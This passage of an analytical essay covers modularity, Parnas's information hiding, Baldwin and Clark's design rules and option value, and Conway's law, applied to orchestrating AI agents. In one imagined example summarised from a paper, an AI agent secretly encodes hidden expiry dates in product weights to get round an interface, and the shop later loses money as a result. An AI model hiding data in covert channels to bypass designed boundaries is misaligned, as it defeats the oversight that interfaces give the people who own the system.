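|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.3% | 61.1% |
| Pair | 56.6% | 41.2% |

In the main experiment, a single agent that sees the constructor outperforms a pair that doesn't by about 31 points. Dividing the work accounts for about half of this gap. It lowers performance by 15.7 points when everyone sees the constructor, a loss Chacón Sartori calls the coordination cost. Hiding the constructor from a single agent lowers performance by 11.2 points, which is the effect of missing information. The other four points or so arise only when the work is divided and the constructor is hidden.

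Even that half may be too high for ordinary pairs. The agents kept their opposed instructions when they could see the constructor, so one of them always had a habit that didn't suit the data. Chacón Sartori reasonably defends this as a stand-in for the different prompts and styles agents have in practice, but two agents without conflicting instructions would probably clash less often.

The experiment also divided the classes in a way that went against Parnas's advice. He recommended putting a data structure and all the procedures that read or change it in one module. Giving alternate methods to different agents splits that module, so both agents have to know how the class stores its data. The experiment therefore measures the loss from a bad division, and a pair that followed his rule might have lost much less. The full specification helped these pairs the way the napkin helped Jan. It gave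 both sides the details of a shared decision, so any later change to that decision would affect the work of both.

### Do language models need information hiding?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues argued in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (November 2026) that information hiding is mainly a remedy for a human weakness. People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so programmers divide software into pieces small enough to understand. Language models can take in up to millions of tokens (pieces of words) of code at once, but they keep no memory between sessions. A human programmer can fill in what an interface leaves out by remembering why a colleague built something a certain way, but a model can only guess. Wang and colleagues call hiding a kind of "sensory deprivation" for a model.

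Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined shop system whose interface hides the expiry dates of food. An AI agent that needs the dates encodes them in the last decimal places of each product's weight. Later, another agent rounds off a weight that looks too precise, which erases the date, and the shop starts selling fresh stock at a 99% discount. Wang and colleagues propose making all the code visible to AI agents and replacing fixed boundaries with automatic signals. These would steer the agents away from risky edits, such as changes to code that many other parts use. The paper includes no experiments.

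Some evidence supports their diagnosis. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents and found that agents that gathered context before editing succeeded more often. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked models to update code for invented software libraries, which the models could not have seen in training. Without the rules or the source files, the models completed none of 154 trials. With both in the prompt, they met at least nine of the twelve requirements in 299 of 300 trials. In other tests, agents that lacked a fact often made up a file or guessed a value. Some models always reported being stuck, while others never did.

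But these results favour giving a worker the right facts, as a good interface does, not necessarily all of them. Mohammadi and colleagues found that a fact worked equally well whether it was next to the edit or at the far end of a 128,000-character prompt. In a few small exploratory runs, irrelevant code did harm when it was inside files that the agent had to read. Models, like people, can use only a limited amount of information at once, though their limit is far higher. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes context rot, in which a model reasons less well as its input grows, so the amount it can use effectively is often much smaller than the official limit.

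Explicit module boundaries also seem to help models. Golatkar and colleagues gave AI agents different kinds of specification for rebuilding existing programs. Agents failed an average of 21.0% of tests when given a "skeleton" that set out the modules, their functions and what each function must guarantee, compared with 40.7% when given the best specifications that described only the program's behaviour. The skeleton also led to code that was easier to maintain. Excessively detailed skeletons made the results worse, especially for smaller models. However, the researchers derived the skeletons from finished programs, so they already knew a division that worked. The agents also saw the whole skeleton, so the experiment is better evidence for clear boundaries than for hiding information.

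Parnas claimed that his division would contain changes as well as make the program easier to understand. If every module depends on how the program stores its lines, a new storage method affects all of them, however much the programmer can remember. Wang and colleagues think the main purpose of hiding information is to spare human memory, though they accept that it also limits unintended interactions, helps with verification and lets parts change independently.

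An AI agent could rewrite all the modules of the keyword index in minutes, so the number of modules a change affects may matter less. Finding everything that relied on the old decision is harder. Lyu and colleagues studied long runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol built whole programs. When working features broke and the researchers could identify the cause, it was most often an edit to code that every input passes through, usually a new error check that also rejected valid inputs. Such edits caused 15 of 27 of these failures for agents working alone and 15 of 22 for teams. In 14 of the 15 team cases, the agent had tested its edit, but not on any input that the edit had broken. These agents could read all the code, but they did not find what depended on the line they were changing.

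An AI agent might be able to read the inside of every module without relying on it, if automatic checks rejected any code that bypassed an interface. This would answer much of Wang and colleagues' objection and still limit how far changes spread. But the checks would catch only direct use of another module's internals. They would miss an assumption like the one on the napkin, which Jan's team built into its own code. Parnas saw this danger in his first paper on the subject. According to a blog summary, *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), he considered it harmful, not merely useless, to tell other teams how a module works inside.

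Information hiding can also help people keep control of the goal, because a person who can't read a million lines of code can still compare one part with its interface. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would make line-by-line review impossible, and that people would instead set the thresholds for the signals that guide the agents. They also concede that these signals are too weak for medical devices, financial records or aircraft, which would need limits that no agent can cross.

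## Design rules: what it costs and what it earns to make a system modular

In *Design Rules: The Power of Modularity* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, two professors at Harvard Business School, used the history of computers to explain how engineers make a system modular and when the effort is worthwhile. Baldwin came from finance, and Clark had studied how firms develop technology. Their book takes up how people find a good set of parts, which Simon did not explain, and how much a good set is worth, which Parnas did not estimate.

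In Clark and Baldwin's theory, engineers make a system modular by fixing some decisions early and announcing them to everyone. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (2002) calls these decisions *design rules*. A module is "visible" if it contains design rules, which the makers of the other modules must obey, and "hidden" if the decisions inside it don't affect decisions anywhere else. The makers of a hidden module can therefore change those decisions without consulting anyone, as long as they follow the design rules.

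### Lunch in a design structure matrix

A *design structure matrix* is a square table that marks which design decisions depend on which others. Each decision has a row and a column, and a cross means that the decision in that row depends on the one at the top of that column. These are four decisions for the conference, before anyone has agreed on any rules:

| | Session times | Poster layout | Serving plan | Menu |
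|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session times | – | x | x | |
| Poster layout | x | – | x | |
| Serving plan | x | x | – | x |
| Menu | | | x | – |

The programme committee makes the first two decisions and the caterers make the last two. Session times have to leave long enough to serve lunch, and the poster boards have to leave room for the buffet. The serving plan depends on both. Four of the eight crosses link one group's decisions to the other's, so the groups would have to keep talking to each other.

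Now the organisers add a rule that lunch is in the dining room from 12:30 to 1:30 and the foyer is for posters.

| | Lunch rule | Session times | Poster layout | Serving plan | Menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch rule | – | | | | |
| Session times | x | – | x | | |
| Poster layout | x | x | – | | |
| Serving plan | x | | | – | x |
| Menu | | | | x | – |

The crosses between the two groups are gone. Both groups now depend on the rule and can work separately without clashing over the foyer. But the rule excludes some good plans. Serving lunch among the posters might have started more conversations, but nobody will consider it now. If the dining room turns out to be too small, a new rule will affect three of the other four decisions.

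The organisers could write this rule only because they knew where the crosses were. Gamba and Fusari note in *Valuing modularity as a real option* (2009) that a designer must know all the dependencies to write a complete set of rules, and that learning them takes research. The cost usually rises with the number of modules, because more modules need more rules to fit together.

A table of the dependencies among 100 decisions has 9,900 cells that might need a cross. Baldwin later acknowledged that the expense of filling in such tables had deterred most companies. Often only the people who do a job know what it depends on, and they may not be aware that they know it, so an analyst has to interview them one by one. Most companies instead find the dependencies when they cause errors and delays. An analyst can't trace the dependencies in a process that nobody has run yet.

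### IBM's System/360

Baldwin and Clark's main case is System/360, a family of computers that IBM designed in the early 1960s. Until then, engineers had designed each new computer from scratch, and programs written for one model would not run on the next. Customers who wanted better hardware had to rewrite their software. Supporting the old systems was becoming "a problem of nightmarish proportions", according to their book, as quoted in Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000).

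IBM decided that every processor in the new family, from the smallest to the largest, would run the same programs. Its engineers also standardised the connections between processors and equipment such as storage devices and printers. With these design rules in place, teams working on different machines could decide everything else themselves, and customers could replace one machine without replacing the rest.

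IBM's competitors could do the same. The connections were too simple to patent, and other firms began selling equipment that plugged into IBM's processors without its permission. IBM sued and won most of the cases, but by then the newcomers were well established and customers expected open connections. Baldwin and Clark count 12 new branches of the computer industry between 1965 and 1975. More than 200 firms had entered by 1980, and four-fifths of them made modules instead of whole systems. That year, the combined market value of the industry's other firms passed IBM's.

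This is good evidence that clear rules can let hundreds of organisations contribute to one system without a common manager, but weaker evidence that the rules caused the industry to break up, because it is a single case in which one event followed another. Baldwin has accepted this criticism.

Baldwin and Clark also drew six kinds of change from this history, which they called operators. Designers can make two of them in any system, but the other four only in a system that is already modular.

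- *Splitting* turns one design into several modules.
- *Substitution* replaces a module with a better version, such as another firm's storage device.
- *Augmenting* adds a module that does something new. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, did this for personal computers.
- *Excluding* leaves modules out, so that a firm can sell a minimal system and extend it later.
- *Inversion* takes a function that several modules each contain and makes it a shared module. The conference does this when one registration record replaces three private spreadsheets.
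- *Porting* makes a module work in other systems, as programmers did with the Unix operating system.

Baldwin hoped designers would plan their work with these operators, but few did. She now thinks people change complex systems in bundles, because one change is often worthless without another. An owner who hands out changes one at a time, as bounded subtasks, may therefore never see the value of making two together.

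### The value of replacing one part at a time

Hora's assemblies limited how much work he lost when he was interrupted. Baldwin and Clark describe how modules also let designers keep the improvements and throw away the failures.

Suppose the society is considering a new caterer and a new website. Each is equally likely to turn out £1,000 better or £1,000 worse than the present one, and the society can find out by a trial before it commits. If one contractor offers both as a package, the society gains only when both are better. It then has a one in four chance of gaining £2,000, so the package is worth £500 on average. If the society can accept one and refuse the other, each is worth £500 on average, for a total of £1,000.

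Economists call the right to take a course of action without the obligation to do so an option. A *real option* concerns a project or a design, where a financial option might concern shares. The right to replace a module is a real option, and the theory values a modular system by adding up these rights. Cai, Huynh and Xie, in *A Framework and Tool Supports for Testing Modularity of Software Design*, give a compact version of the formula. With slightly simpler symbols, the net option value of module i is

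NOVᵢ = the largest value, over all k, of [ σᵢ √nᵢ Q(k) − cᵢ k − Zᵢ ]

The terms have these meanings:

- σᵢ is the module's *technical potential*, which measures how widely new versions vary in value. It is low for a part that nobody expects to improve.
- nᵢ is the size of the module, for example its share of all the design decisions. The standard deviation of one new version's value is σᵢ√nᵢ.
- k is the number of independent attempts, or experiments, at a new version.
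- Q(k) is the expected value of the best of k attempts, in standard deviations. It counts as zero when every attempt is worse than the existing version, because the designers then keep what they have.
- cᵢ is the cost of one attempt, including the cost of testing it.
- Zᵢ is the cost of visibility, meaning the cost of redesigning other modules that depend on this one.

If the values of new versions follow a normal distribution, Q(1) is about 0.40, Q(2) is 0.68, Q(3) is 0.89 and Q(10) is 1.54. Each further attempt adds less than the one before, so eventually another attempt costs more than it is likely to add. The whole system's value is its present value plus the net option values of all its modules, minus the cost of creating the design rules.

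The formula shows how much splitting is worth before costs. For a system of size N that nobody has divided, one attempt at a new version has an expected value of 0.40 × σ√N. If designers split it into m equal modules, each has size N/m, and one attempt at each module gives a total of

m × 0.40 × σ√(N/m) = √m × 0.40 × σ√N.

Splitting a system into m modules therefore multiplies the option value by the square root of m. Four modules double it, and 25 modules multiply it by five. This is because good and bad results largely cancel out in a large redesign, whereas designers who can judge each module separately can keep only the good results. The square-root rule holds if the modules succeed or fail independently and splitting leaves the total variation unchanged.

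Making several attempts at each module raises the value further. Twenty-five attempts at each of 25 modules would be worth about 25 times as much as one attempt at the whole, again before costs. In a thought experiment based on System/360, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as a comparable undivided one.

### When the costs cancel the gain

In this invented example, designers have to pay for redesigns, tests and design rules. Suppose the value of new versions of a whole system has a standard deviation of 100 units. Redesigning the whole system once costs 20 units, and redesigning one module costs its share of that. Testing each attempt costs five units, however small the module is. On average, redesigning one module also requires redesigning a tenth of the others, because they depend on it. The design rules cost one unit per module, and an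 undivided system needs none.

The table uses the number of attempts that gives the best result in each case.

| Modules | Attempts at each | Expected gain | Redesign | Testing | Visibility | Design rules | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 68 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 3 | 178 | 60 | 60 | 6 | 4 | 48 |
| 9 | 2 | 204 | 40 | 90 | 16 | 9 | 49 |
| 25 | 1 | 199 | 20 | 125 | 48 | 25 | −19 |

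A system divided into four or nine modules is worth more than twice as much as the undivided system. With 25 modules, the cost of testing cancels most of the gain, and the costs of visibility and the design rules exceed what remains, so the designers would do better to leave the system whole. Too fine a division may also do harm that the formula leaves out, since in the simulations of *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* it could stop a system from improving at all.

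Even these testing costs may be too low, because they assume that designers can test each new module separately and rely on good modules to make a good whole. Testing every combination of old and new versions of 25 modules would require 2²⁵ tests, or about 34 million. *Architectural valuation using the design structure matrix and real options theory* (Sharman and Yassine, 2007) extended the method to account for testing costs and differences in module size.

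AI agents change the costs unevenly. Suppose they made redesign free in this example, but each test still cost five units. The undivided system would then be worth about 104 units, because designers could try ten complete versions and keep the best. The four-module system would be worth about 130, only a quarter more instead of over twice as much. This comparison favors the undivided system because it assumes that testing the whole costs no more than testing one part. Even so, cheap redesign weakens one of the main economic reasons for dividing work, and an owner who wants bounded subtasks for safety may have to pay for the division.

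The formula also applies only to work that meets certain conditions, which Baldwin and Clark list in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*. For example, the outcome must be uncertain beforehand, and people must be able to rank the results afterwards and reject the bad ones. Drafts of a conference website meet these conditions, but possible themes for the conference hardly do, because the society can hold the conference only once and will never see how the other themes would have worked.

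### The keyword index again

Parnas compared his two divisions of the keyword index program by counting the modules that each change would affect. Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, applied Baldwin and Clark's method to the same two designs. They represented the designs in an extended form of the design structure matrix and valued them as options. The results were consistent with Parnas's conclusions.

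Parnas's advice fits closely with the formula. In the formula, a decision that is likely to change has high technical potential, and hiding it, as he advised, lowers the cost of visibility. In his division by processing step, the way the lines are stored has such a high cost of visibility that the option to improve it may be worth nothing.

This was a useful but easy check on the theory, because the program is tiny and software engineers had accepted Parnas's answer for decades. The agreement shows that the formula can express his reasoning, but not that it could identify the better of two large designs when nobody already knows the answer.

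Cai and colleagues came closer to such a case. They compared two designs for part of a drawing program, in which other parts must respond when a figure changes. One design was standard object-oriented, and the other used aspect-oriented programming, a technique for collecting code that would otherwise be scattered across many modules. An earlier analysis had judged the aspect-oriented design better by considering one change at a time. Cai and colleagues instead calculated the option value as changes accumulated.

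| Further properties of the figures to track | Object-oriented | Aspect-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.17 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 3.94 |
| 3 | 4.28 | 4.04 |
| 4 | 4.61 | 4.15 |

The aspect-oriented design started ahead but fell behind after the third new property. Each property required a new module that depended on the figures, which made the figures harder to change. When the program had to track more kinds of object instead, the aspect-oriented design kept its lead. To choose the better division, designers would have needed to foresee which changes would come, as Parnas had said.

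### The estimate nobody could make

To use the formula, you need a number for technical potential, σ. Traders can estimate how much a share price will vary from its past prices, but a new processor design has none. Users of Cai and colleagues' software have to enter their own estimate. When companies tried to apply the theory, they most often asked Baldwin where to get σ. She had no answer, and after about 15 years she concluded that for many technologies there is no reliable way to estimate it.

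The difficulty is serious because misjudging this number by a factor of two in either direction changes the advice. In the example with four possible divisions, suppose the standard deviation is 50 units instead of 100. No attempt at any module is then worth its cost, and the best policy is to leave the system alone. If it is 200, the best of the four is the version with 25 modules, which is worth about 393 units, compared with 109 for the undivided system.

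In *Design Rules, Volume 2*, Baldwin (2024) responded by giving up numerical estimates and looking for results that hold for any distribution. One such result, in the theory from the start, is that before costs, the right to accept or reject each part separately is worth at least as much as the right to accept or reject them all together. The caterer and website examples illustrate this without assuming a bell curve. However, the result doesn't give the size of the gain, so an owner can't use it alone to decide whether a particular set of design rules is worth writing.

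She also replaced the design structure matrix with a quicker method, in which an analyst lists the components of a system and marks each as essential or optional. In a cake, for example, flour is essential and icing is optional. The list shows less than the full matrix, but it helps in choosing bounded subtasks because it identifies which failures would stop the whole project. The society could still hold its conference if the dinner went wrong, but not if the hall fell through.

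When every step in a process is essential, variation in the steps reduces output. *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry* (Baldwin, 2017) contrasts platforms, on which people can add and replace components, with factory processes, in which each item must pass through a series of necessary steps. A factory can produce no more than its slowest step allows. Suppose each step can handle either 80 or 120 items on a given day, with equal probability. One step averages 100 items a day. Two steps average 90, because both handle 120 only a quarter of the time, and five steps average about 81.

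In a process like this, dividing the work more finely lowers output unless somebody finds and improves the slowest step. According to Baldwin, nineteenth-century factories hired a new layer of staff to do this using stopwatches and production schedules, and the technology made central control advantageous. A chain of bounded subtasks works the same way when each subtask needs the result of the one before. Its owner can't simply discard the failures, and someone has to watch the whole chain.

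### Who writes the rules

People can make work modular that was not modular before. Computers themselves were no easier to divide in 1964 than in 1950, but by 1964 engineers had built enough of them to know which design decisions affected which. Gamba and Fusari add that a design may seem interconnected only because its designer knows too little about it. The jobs that people can divide today are therefore a poor guide to those they will be able to divide in twenty years. This supports Drexler's proposal, since the share of work suitable for bounded subtasks can grow.

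The growth depends on knowledge gained by doing the work undivided. The society learned about the foyer by running conferences, and IBM's engineers learned from machines they had designed from scratch. In a new field, somebody has to do the first few projects without good design rules. If AI systems do that work, they may be the only ones with enough knowledge of the dependencies to write the rules.

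Writing the rules involves far more decisions than stating the goal. IBM's engineers chose to make the smallest processor run the same programs as the largest, a requirement that does not follow from the goal "sell computers that businesses want." Their choice affected how every later machine in the family worked and which other firms could enter the market. Similarly, the society's goal of bringing its field together leaves open whether people eat among the posters.

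Rules are also hard to correct later, because so many modules depend on them. In the 25-module version of the example, redesigning one module costs 0.8 units. If one module contains rules that the other 24 follow, replacing it means redesigning those 24 as well, which costs about 19 units. One attempt at a better version is expected to gain only eight units, and extra attempts cost too much to make up the difference. So the designers would keep a poor set of rules even though they replaced everything else.

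An owner who states only the goal therefore leaves these decisions to whoever divides the work. An AI orchestrator could draft the rules and ask for approval, and a person could read them quickly because they are much shorter than the work they govern. Noticing what the rules exclude is harder, and someone who had never run a conference would see nothing wrong with the lunch rule.

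## Conway's law: how the division of workers shapes the product

The way workers are divided can settle part of a design before anyone has discussed it. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the computer scientist Melvin Conway argued that when an organisation designs a system, the design will copy the organisation's own pattern of communication. Conway later wrote that *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis, and that the computing magazine *Datamation* then published it. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360, named the idea Conway's law.

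An orchestrator who assigns bounded subtasks usually also decides which workers can talk to each other. If Conway was right, that decision affects the structure of the finished product.

### Conway's argument

Every part of a system has a designer, who may be one person or a group. Conway reasoned that the designers of two connected parts must have communicated to agree on an interface, while designers of unconnected parts had nothing to negotiate. A diagram of the parts and their connections therefore matches a diagram of the designers and their communication, once parts designed by the same group are merged into one point. Mathematicians call this kind of match a homomorphism.

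One of Conway's examples was a research contractor with eight people to write compilers for two programming languages, COBOL and ALGOL. (A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run.) The contractor assigned five people to the COBOL compiler and three to the ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

Conway put the word "proof" in quotation marks. He admitted in a note that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation. If it isn't trivial, he thought it might rest on the observation that people in a design group almost never compromise their design to suit another group unless they have to.

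A working connection between two parts is good evidence that somebody agreed on it, because parts seldom fit together by luck. The rest of the argument is much weaker, since two groups can talk every day and still keep their parts separate, and two parts can affect each other even if their makers have never spoken. For example, the caterers and the programme committee both planned to use the foyer without agreeing on anything. Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, call such ties latent dependencies and note that they can make a system break down. Keeping workers apart therefore prevents them from agreeing on interfaces, but it doesn't make their work less interdependent.

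Conway also thought that each act of delegation rules out some designs, because the people who would have to agree on them no longer talk. He concluded that any group organised enough to start designing is already biased towards some designs. If the society gives the talks to one committee and the posters to another, and the two never meet, the conference will probably have separate programmes for talks and posters. A session in which speakers introduce the posters on their own theme would need both committees, so it is unlikely.

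### A description, a constraint and a piece of advice

Read as a description, Conway's law is the claim that the pattern of communication in an organisation tends to match the pattern of dependence in what it makes. This match is called *mirroring*. The description doesn't specify which pattern causes the other. At about the same time as Conway, and apparently without knowing of him, the organisation theorist James Thompson argued that the structure of the organisation should follow from the work, with managers grouping people whose tasks depend on each other.

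If Conway's law is read as a constraint, it means that an organisation's existing structure limits what its members can design. To establish this, a researcher has to compare different organisations that make the same thing, or change an organisation and see whether its designs change too. Counting cases where an organisation and its product have matching structures is not enough.

Many managers treat the law as advice to choose the design they want and then shape the organisation to fit it. Conway recommended organising a design effort according to the need for communication, but he noted that this need depends on the design people currently have in mind. Since the first design is almost never the best, he concluded that the organisation has to stay flexible. LeadDev's *How to build engineering teams in the AI era* (2026) recommends a "Reverse Conway Method" to firms that use AI programming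 tools, on the theory that these tools amplify a team's existing habits. The advice is useful only if an organisation's structure really constrains its designs, since otherwise reorganising the team would not change the design.

### The same product from different organisations

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested the constraint by comparing software products that do the same job. Volunteers in many countries had written some of them as open-source software, and small teams in one place had written the others. For example, GnuCash, a personal finance program, had 138 contributors from 27 countries, while a handful of programmers at a single site wrote its commercial counterpart, MyBooks. If the law holds, the loosely coupled groups of volunteers should produce more modular software than the tightly coupled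 teams.

To measure modularity, MacCormack and colleagues recorded which code files call functions in which other files. They used this to calculate the *propagation cost*, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through a chain of calls. Suppose a program has six files. A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. A change to F could affect E, then C, then A. Including each file paired with itself, there are 36 ordered pairs of files. In 15 of them, a change to the first file could affect the second, so the propagation cost is 15/36, or 42%.

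If the matrix M marks direct calls, M² marks chains of two calls and M³ marks chains of three. The propagation cost is the share of nonzero cells in the sum M⁰ + M¹ + M² + M³ + ….

Propagation cost depends on the pattern of calls as well as their number. In this example, removing the call from A to B lowers it to 36%, but removing the call from C to E lowers it to 31%, because the second call is part of more chains.

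| Products compared | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance: GnuCash and MyBooks | 7.7% | 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor: AbiWord and StarWriter | 8.3% | 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet: Gnumeric and StarCalc | 23.6% | 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system: Linux and Solaris | 7.2% | 22.6% | 3.1 |
| Operating system: Linux and Apple's XNU | 7.2% | 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database: MySQL and Berkeley DB | 11.3% | 43.2% | 3.8 |

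In every pair compared, changes could spread further in the product of the tightly coupled team. MacCormack and colleagues report differences of up to a factor of eight, but the largest difference within any pair is about a factor of six. Only products of different kinds, such as Linux and StarCalc, differ by a factor of nearly eight.

The spreadsheets are an exception. Gnumeric has a much higher propagation cost than the other open-source products, and it had few regular contributors. One person made almost 40% of the recorded changes, and four people made about 70%. In Apache, an open-source web server with a propagation cost below 1%, the top four contributors made less than a quarter. This fits Conway's law, although the researchers looked for the explanation only after seeing the result. They also point out that the tangled code may have kept the number of contributors low, because newcomers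 find a tangled program hard to work on.

The same doubt applies to the whole comparison, because volunteers may choose to join projects that are already modular, and founders may make a program modular to attract them. Most of the open-source products also came later and could have benefited from what the industry had learned, though Linux and Solaris date from about the same time. The two kinds of organisation differ in goals, location and authority as well as communication, so the study can't show which of these differences matters. It is good evidence that products that do the same job can have very different structures, but weaker evidence that communication determines those structures.

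### What 142 studies found

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies that examined both the dependencies in a product and the ties between the people who made it, such as communication, a shared workplace or a shared employer. Of these studies, 68 tested only whether the pattern of ties matched the pattern of dependencies.

| What the researchers studied | Matched | Partly matched | Did not match |
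|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries over time | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work inside one firm | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and their suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| What firms know | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances of firms | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Open collaborative projects | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Mirroring is therefore common inside firms and between buyers and suppliers, but most of the studies of open projects did not find it. This is compatible with the result for GnuCash and Linux, because a product can be highly modular even when its contributors move freely among the modules. MacCormack and colleagues compared how modular whole products were, while many of the studies in the review looked for a match between particular modules and the people who worked on them.

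The other 74 studies, 64 of them on firms, examined how well mirrored and unmirrored organisations performed. Mirrored organisations did well in 21 studies and badly in six, while unmirrored ones did well in 13 and badly in ten. Matching the organisation to the work is therefore a reasonable default, but far from a law. Some firms have also deliberately given a product a different structure from their own. When outside programmers rejected the code of the Mozilla web browser as too complex, a team inside Netscape redesigned it to be more modular without changing what it did.

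All ten failures without mirroring had the same cause, which Colfer and Baldwin call premature modularisation. The firms had divided their work as if the product were modular, but its parts still depended on each other in ways nobody had found. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, Ford quickly handed the design and testing of whole car modules to its suppliers, and the attempt failed. Hyundai moved more slowly, working out the dependencies as it went, and appeared to be succeeding.

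### Firms that know more than they make

In a 2001 study of complex systems that many firms build together, Stefano Brusoni and colleagues found that the firms responsible for the whole system "know more than they make". These firms bought most of the parts but kept experts in the technologies inside them, yet in theory a firm that assembles modules should need to know only their interfaces if each module hides its inner decisions.

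Colfer and Baldwin use the term "partial mirroring" for a firm that divides tasks along the lines of the modules but doesn't divide knowledge the same way. Twenty of the studies of performance found firms that did this, and all of those firms did well. Researchers like to study successful firms, so there may be failures that nobody wrote about. Still, the explanation for these firms' success is convincing. Where technology is changing, parts depend on each other in ways their designers haven't noticed, and only someone who understands both parts is likely to see the dependency.

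Dividing work between firms can fail when they lack shared knowledge. Chrysler hired a supplier to design a windscreen wiper for the Jeep Cherokee and gave it a written interface specification. The supplier misunderstood some of the specification, the design failed, and the two firms had to start over. On the second attempt, their engineers met in person and telephoned each other daily, and the design worked.

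These findings count against Drexler's assumption that the knowledge needed to manage specialists overlaps only slightly with what the specialists know. That may be true of a settled business like his chemicals company. But whoever joins the parts of a new kind of product seems to need to know a good deal about what is inside them. Someone who knew only the goal and a list of interfaces would be in the position Chrysler was in before the phone calls began.

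### Working through a shared artefact

In open projects, people who have never exchanged a message can work on closely related code. Developers in different parts of the world contributed to the same module of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, on the same day. Entrants in some programming contests could copy and change each other's code, and the winning entries combined the work of dozens of rivals.

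These contributors coordinate through the code itself, getting from it information that colleagues in a firm would have to pass on in conversation. Each person looks at the current state of the code, changes it, and sees whether it still works, and the next person starts from the result. Social insects coordinate in a similar way by responding to what other insects have built, which biologists call *stigmergy*.

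This works only if everyone can see and change the work, tests are quick, and mistakes are easy to undo. Colfer and Baldwin add that each contributor must be able to make good decisions without knowing what the others are about to do. That is usually true of small repairs. For the most interdependent code, open projects tend to rely on a small core group whose members talk often and look after the whole system.

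An owner could use a shared artefact to coordinate bounded subtasks without letting the workers talk to each other. However, workers who can read everything are no longer limited to an interface, so the owner would lose some of the protection that Parnas wanted from information hiding. The method would also work much better for building a conference website than for choosing the conference's theme, because nobody can try out a theme and then undo it.

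### When the parts must fit together differently

A firm whose organization closely mirrors its product's design can work efficiently for years and then fail when the best design changes. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described this in 1990 among makers of photolithographic equipment, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Each new generation of these machines brought an *architectural innovation*, a change in how the components fit together even if the components themselves stay much the same. Each time, a different firm took the lead in the market.

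The established firms were skilled with the components, but they had organised their teams, and the questions those teams asked each other, around the old connections. They therefore had trouble using the new architecture or even seeing its advantages. Colfer and Baldwin call this the mirroring trap and count five studies that found it. In one, airlines had to ground two fleets of aircraft because of design flaws that arose when firms relied on working relationships from an earlier design.

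The trap is a particular danger for bounded subtasks because each worker can do well while the whole design goes out of date. A team assigned to improve one component will look for a better version of it. The team has no reason to ask whether the product should have different components, and it may not have the information to answer. To avoid the trap, an owner has to pay somebody to review the design across component boundaries, even in years when the review produces nothing.

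### What the law predicts for AI agents

Many AI systems allow workers to communicate only with the orchestrator above them. With 16 workers, this gives 16 channels, compared with 120 if every worker could talk to every other. Conway expected that organisations whose members communicate only along lines of command would design systems that look like their organisation charts. For a team of AI agents, this means a product in separate pieces, with few links except those the orchestrator specified. That would be fine for a set of web pages about different speakers, but it would work badly where the right choice in one part depends on another worker's choice and the orchestrator doesn't know it.

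No published experiment seems to have tested this prediction directly, by varying which AI agents may talk to each other and measuring how strongly the parts of their product depend on each other. A few studies from 2026 test something close to it.

Chacón Sartori treated the shared specification as the agents' communication in Conway's sense. His pairs of agents wrote less compatible code as the specification left out more, which supports the claim that parts rarely fit unless their makers have agreed on something. But he measured whether the code passed its tests, not how its parts were connected.

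In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent gave each worker a subtask without showing it the full task description. As the lead used more workers to write code, the code ended up in more files, much as five programmers produced a compiler with five phases. More files don't necessarily mean fewer dependencies, though. When the researchers let all the agents message each other, only 4% of messages were between workers and scores did not improve, so a lack of communication apparently wasn't what limited these teams. However, the workers shared a workspace, and Samway and colleagues note that the lead could still keep the whole program in view, which may not be possible in larger projects.

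Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, let agents message anyone and recorded whom they chose. This tests Thompson's idea that work shapes communication. When each of eight agents might hold a fragment of one specification, the average agent had repeated exchanges with 5.5 of the other seven. When the work was a chain of steps, the average was 3.0. In the chain, each agent's instructions named only the step just before its own, which probably explains part of the difference.

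One of their tasks, an eight-step calculation of invoices, also shows that permission to talk isn't enough. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. Every failure occurred between the agent that calculated tax, which was told to pass the figure on unrounded, and the agent that formatted the invoices, which was told to round everything once at the end. All ten teams discussed rounding without settling it. In the smaller teams, one agent had both steps and could reconcile the instructions by itself. Destefanis and Aste conclude that every interface needs an owner.

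Wang and colleagues object to copying human organisations at all. ChatDev, for example, gives AI agents the roles of a software company, from chief officers to testers. Wang and colleagues imagine a product manager agent that specifies a feature nobody needs. The developer agent lacks the memory of the project it would need to question the request, so it builds the feature well, and the tester agent approves it. The same failure could occur in any team whose workers learn about the goal only through one specification. Wang and colleagues do accept that familiar roles help people understand AI systems and hold someone accountable for them.

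Conway's law constrains an organisation to the extent that it can't change who talks to whom. A firm may take years to reorganise, but an AI orchestrator can dismiss its workers and divide the job differently within minutes. It could follow Conway's advice almost continuously, provided it can find out when the current division is wrong. A worker that sees only one part is unlikely to notice, so the orchestrator, or the person supervising it, would need to know more about the parts than their interfaces show.

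## Kinds of work that resist being cut
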